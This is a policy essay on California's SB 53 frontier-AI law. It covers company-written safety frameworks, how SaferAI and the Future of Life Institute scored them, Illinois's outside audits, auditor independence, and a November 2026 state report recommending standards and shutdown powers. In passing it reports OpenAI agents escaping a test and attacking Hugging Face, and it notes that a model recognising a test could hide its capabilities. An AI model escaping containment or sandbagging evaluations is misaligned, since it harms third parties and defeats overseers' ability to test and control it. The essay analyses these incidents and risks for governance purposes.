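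The basic reporting duties and the duty to follow a framework will probably survive, and the duty to publish the framework is somewhat more likely to survive than not. The duty to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments is the most vulnerable, at least where the summaries go beyond test results. A legislature worried about this could require particular tests or safeguards directly, since regulating what a developer does raises fewer free-speech problems than regulating what it publishes. The Ninth Circuit similarly suggested that California could regulate emissions instead of making companies write about them. Requiring tests or safeguards would intrude more on AI companies, though, and would give them more reason to ask Congress to preempt the law.

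## Is a company-written plan enough without state standards and outside audits?

A company-written framework is useful evidence, but it probably isn't enough on its own. Two studies have scored the leading developers' frameworks and found that most commit the developers to little, which SB 53 allows. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state go further and write its own safety standards.

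### How the frameworks score

The most detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process each carry a quarter of the weight. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

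The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining their *risk tolerance*, the most risk they are willing to accept. Almost none described a way to look for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

These scores look worse than they are because SaferAI measures the companies against practices that nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to develop. Comparing the companies with each other is fairer. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. That is three times the typical company's score.

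The study has real limits, most of which SaferAI acknowledges. It scores only documents, so a company with strict practices can score badly because its framework is short, and a company can score well for promises it doesn't keep. It also gives credit for having a threshold without checking whether the threshold is too high. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. It published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

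A low score doesn't mean that a company is breaking the law. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a framework that scored 8% might satisfy it. The top score went to Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues assessed because it was more comprehensive than the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53. California therefore probably couldn't enforce the top-scoring policy, and Anthropic has since replaced it.

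One example shows how a company can benefit from writing its own thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

A later assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers some of the revised frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks and follow SaferAI's four headings. The table compares the panel's framework grades with SaferAI's earlier scores for the five companies in both studies.

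| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Panel's framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two studies agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since SaferAI gave the institute its evidence on frameworks. The panel's grades are also less rigorous than the scores, because reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked and not all of them graded every subject. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one reviewer leads Encode, a group that lobbies for AI regulation. The report also shows signs of haste, giving OpenAI's overall grade as C in one place and C+ in another.

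DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral got an F for frameworks, and Alibaba and the Chinese company Z.ai got a D-, because none of the four has published one. Mistral's grade may be unfair. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't require it to publish its full Framework, so a panel that reads public documents can't tell whether Mistral has a confidential framework or none at all.

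The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use. This is modest evidence that the laws have changed what companies write. But the institute also found that the first four companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, which would be the most burdensome commitments to follow.

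Neither study could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face. The institute's index gave OpenAI a joint top grade for risk assessment and praised the breadth of its testing. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The index warns that its grades assume official reports are truthful and that most security practices can't be observed from outside. Even by reading a framework closely, an outsider can't tell whether the test environment is connected to the internet.

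### The case for letting companies write the plan

The two main policy reports of autumn 2026 both defend SB 53's approach and treat it as a beginning. Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, say that governance of advanced AI shouldn't stop at SB 53. They think California must build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI fully automates AI research.

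The strongest argument for letting companies write their own plans is that a legislature can compare twelve different frameworks and see what is practical. If one developer commits to outside testing, its competitors can't easily claim that it is impossible. SaferAI could work out what a company would score by copying its peers only because the peers had made different choices. If a state had imposed a single template in 2023, the twelve companies would have written similar documents and lawmakers would have learned much less.

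Company-written plans can also change faster than statutes. Suppose California had required every developer in 2024 to measure biological risk with a particular set of exam questions. The Future of Life Institute reports that by the first half of 2026, models were increasingly getting near-perfect scores on tests of ability. If every model passes a test, developers can't use it to tell a dangerous model from a safer one. They would still have to run it until legislators passed another bill to repeal the rule, and some would cite the result as proof of diligence.

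The approach has spread partly for these reasons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish frameworks. Its report, *Toward a Federal Framework*, cites the three enacted state laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The weak point of SB 53 is verification. It gives no state agency the job of routinely checking developers' claims, so most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to create and then summarise it.

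At least three contributors to the Carnegie report have a stake in the law. Cuéllar joined Anthropic, another writer moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, moved to OpenAI.

### The case that companies set their own standard

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that led to SB 53, concluded that transparency was insufficient without independent verification, which SB 53 doesn't require. The report used the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding of smoking despite the evidence of its dangers.

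The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted this passage against SB 53 two months after the law was signed. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it predicted that without outside verification, California would probably enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This is plausible because the attorney general would probably learn of the missing hours of testing at Harrow, the invented San Francisco company, only from a whistleblower or after a disaster.

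Outside audits alone wouldn't be enough, because some frameworks contain little to verify. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. They couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. They also criticised developers for making safeguards depend on what competitors do, which lets the whole industry weaken them together. An auditor could find that each of these companies had followed its framework, and the public would still be no safer.

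### How the Illinois audit works

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. Large frontier developers will need one every year from 2028. A company that first qualified as large on 1 January 2029 would have 90 days, until 1 April, before the duty began.

The Illinois auditor must be independent and can read the passages that a developer redacts. If Harrow redacts its biological threshold, the auditor can still tell whether Harrow applied it, though the public can't.

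The most obvious use of an audit is to check whether a developer has followed its framework. Harrow's auditor would start with the promise that two outside teams will each test for 200 hours. The auditor could then ask for the contracts, invoices, test logs and the record of the meeting where Harrow's leadership approved the release. If either team had tested for only 150 hours, Harrow would have violated its framework, whatever the test results were. There would be no violation if Harrow had lowered the figure to 150 before the release and published the change.

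SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows what a useful audit report contains. The auditor would have assessed the developer's steps to comply, listed any breaches, recommended improvements and examined whether the managers responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead auditor would have signed the report to certify its results. The developer would have published a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one.

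An auditor's signature of this kind certifies compliance with the law. It doesn't certify that the model is safe, though a developer's marketing department may be tempted to blur the difference. Outside checks can answer three separate questions, and the law currently provides for only some of them:

| Question | What the checker compares | Where the law provides for it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its framework? | The company's records with its framework | Illinois, from 2028 |
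| Does the framework demand enough? | The framework with an outside standard | EU, where the Framework must be state-of-the-art; recommended in California |
| Do the safeguards work? | The model's behaviour with what the company claims | EU, where the AI Office can test models; recommended in California |

### Who picks the auditor?

An auditor's formal independence may not be enough. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

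For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the plants then cut their pollution. If Harrow, by contrast, chooses and pays its auditor and decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor has a reason to interpret "where appropriate" generously. The temptation may be stronger than in Gujarat, because an opinion about whether a company met a vague promise is harder to check than a pollution reading.

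New York City already has a law requiring audits of a different kind of AI. Since 2023, employers there that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote have needed a yearly independent audit for bias. For *Auditing Work* (2024), a study cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people working under the law. They found that it didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors and the companies they audited filled the gaps themselves, in ways that failed to protect job applicants.

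Illinois avoids the first of these problems because revenue and computing power determine which developers need an audit, but the second could easily recur.

### California's laws on auditors

California is regulating AI auditors before it requires anyone to hire them. The governor's office describes two recently signed laws in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 sets up a system of *independent verification organisations*, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

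Neither law appears to require frontier developers to undergo audits, since the governor's office presents mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal. Still, it makes sense to establish a pool of qualified auditors before requiring audits. If a state requires audits when nobody is qualified to do them, the audits will be poor, and the people who did them will then be the ones with experience. Newsom issued an executive order in September 2026 telling agencies to implement both laws faster. If California's registry is working by 2028, developers could use it to find auditors for Illinois too.

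Accountancy may be the model here. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the auditor legislation lists the state's Board of Accountancy among the relevant existing bodies. Accountants can lose their licences for signing false accounts, which gives them a reason to risk displeasing a client. But they also have detailed standards to apply, which AI auditors lack.

As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against some injury lawsuits if an approved body had certified its model. This protection would be worth a lot of money, so companies would look for the body that granted certificates most easily. Any future version of the idea would need strong controls on who issues them.

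### What California's November report recommends

On 18 November 2026, the Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report that Newsom's order had requested. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the governor's office, its main recommendations are:

- The state should set baseline safety standards that all AI companies must follow.
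- Companies should undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more safety incidents and have verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

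The first recommendation is the largest change, because the company would no longer choose its own minimum standard. Harrow could still write its own framework, but if the state required two outside testing teams, Harrow couldn't promise only one. The recommendation also seems to reach well beyond SB 53's large frontier developers. "All AI companies" includes a two-person start-up that adapts someone else's model, and a baseline for that start-up seems unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. The legislature would probably do better to keep a threshold.

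A model used inside a company can cause harm before outside testing is finished, a risk that SB 53 barely addresses. Independent testing before and during training would help. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and that OpenAI finished this testing only after some period of broad internal use.

An emergency shutdown power would be useful for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it. Someone also has to notice the emergency, and OpenAI has said that it learned from the company its agents were attacking that it had lost control of them. The requirement for *verified* containment procedures may therefore matter more than the shutdown power.

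The cap on recursive self-improvement is the least developed idea. The governor's office defines the term as a model designing its own successor without human input. A developer could avoid that definition by having an engineer approve each design, even if the engineer understood little of it. A workable cap would require measuring how much of the research AI does, and the state would have to get that information from the developers.

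These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to act on them that month and said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Reich said a frontier developer's staff cafeteria gets more oversight than its models do. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), which reports both remarks, draws on the governor's press releases and quotes only supporters. Reich's comparison is more accurate for California than for Europe, where the Commission has been able to test models since August.

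Newsom has changed his position considerably. He vetoed SB 1047, which already included the outside audits and the means of shutting models down that his administration now recommends.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI also called for a stronger SB 53 in August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that already pays for outside testing has a commercial reason to want a stricter law, because its competitors would have to pay for testing too.

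A sceptic would read the request, alongside OpenAI's federal proposal of 2 June, as an attempt to shape a state law that OpenAI expects to become the national ceiling. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a California think tank, explains that the proposal seeks a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the recent state laws into federal law and then stop the states from making their own. The proposal would also strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

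Both readings can be true. A national law based on Illinois's act could extend outside audits to every large American developer, which would be a clear improvement on SB 53. It could also prevent California from adopting the November recommendations. In July, before the August request, the Future of Life Institute's panel had advised OpenAI to align its policy positions with its safety commitments. OpenAI's response to a California bill containing state-written standards would be a better test of its intentions than a general call for a stronger law.

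### Outside checks on climate plans

Climate law offers a limited precedent for outside checks. Under the CSRD, a company's sustainability report needs *limited assurance*, in which an auditor states that it has found nothing to suggest the report is materially wrong. The EU had planned to consider moving to *reasonable assurance*, the stricter level used for annual accounts, but the Omnibus dropped that plan. California's SB 253 provides for reasonable assurance of companies' Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2030.

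A climate auditor checks what a company has disclosed about its transition plan. The auditor doesn't certify that the company is carrying out the plan, and Article 22 of the CSDDD didn't require an audit of that either. A steelmaker could have passed its assurance review while neglecting its plan, as long as it described the plan accurately and didn't misstate its progress. Illinois's audit could be stronger if auditors use their access to compare a developer's conduct with its promises.

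Climate auditors also have an easier job than AI evaluators because they can measure emissions in tonnes, using accounting rules that companies have applied for two decades. The large accountancy firms already have staff who know how to do this. Two competent auditors examining the same steelworks should get similar figures, but competent AI evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether a model gives meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

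### Are there auditors and measures good enough?

Much of the dispute over SB 53 is about timing. Singer and colleagues want independent verification, and supporters of state standards accept that some rules will become obsolete. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can check companies well enough yet, and whether there is anything sensible to check them against.

The sceptics are right to raise doubts about auditors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, found that outside audits of developers weren't standardised and that the effectiveness of frameworks remained uncertain. The few organisations with the right skills are small, and some take payment from the developers they evaluate. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that testing a model's behaviour can't establish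 the kind of claim that regulators now ask for. A model that recognises a test could hide its capabilities, and this might fool an outside tester as easily as the company.

This objection is much stronger against testing models than against auditing conduct. Ordinary auditors with some technical help could already find out, without any new science, whether Harrow's testers worked 200 hours, whether its monitoring was switched on, and whether the person who approved a release had the authority to refuse. Illinois's long delay gives auditors time to prepare, and without a mandate firms would have little reason to train staff for this work.

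SaferAI's results suggest that a state could start with governance measures. A company that copied its peers' best commitments would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that are still being developed. A state could therefore rely largely on existing practices if it required a senior risk officer, an internal audit team and a named person with power to stop a release. It would have less to rely on if it set the exact level of biological capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell.

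Some technical standards also seem ready for the state to adopt. California could require developers to physically disconnect a test environment from the internet before removing a model's safeguards, even without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Several developers got this wrong in 2026, and an inspector could check it in an afternoon. Thresholds that are harder to set could stay in company frameworks for longer, as Bailey and the Carnegie paper prefer, while auditors report each year on how the companies' choices differ.

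Waiting also carries a risk, and its size depends on how fast AI improves. If serious incidents remain rare and small, a few more years of company-written plans would produce better standards at little risk. But the Carnegie paper itself predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more consequential. If that is right, a rough rule in 2027 may be more useful than a well-designed one in 2030, particularly if the legislature lets an agency revise it.
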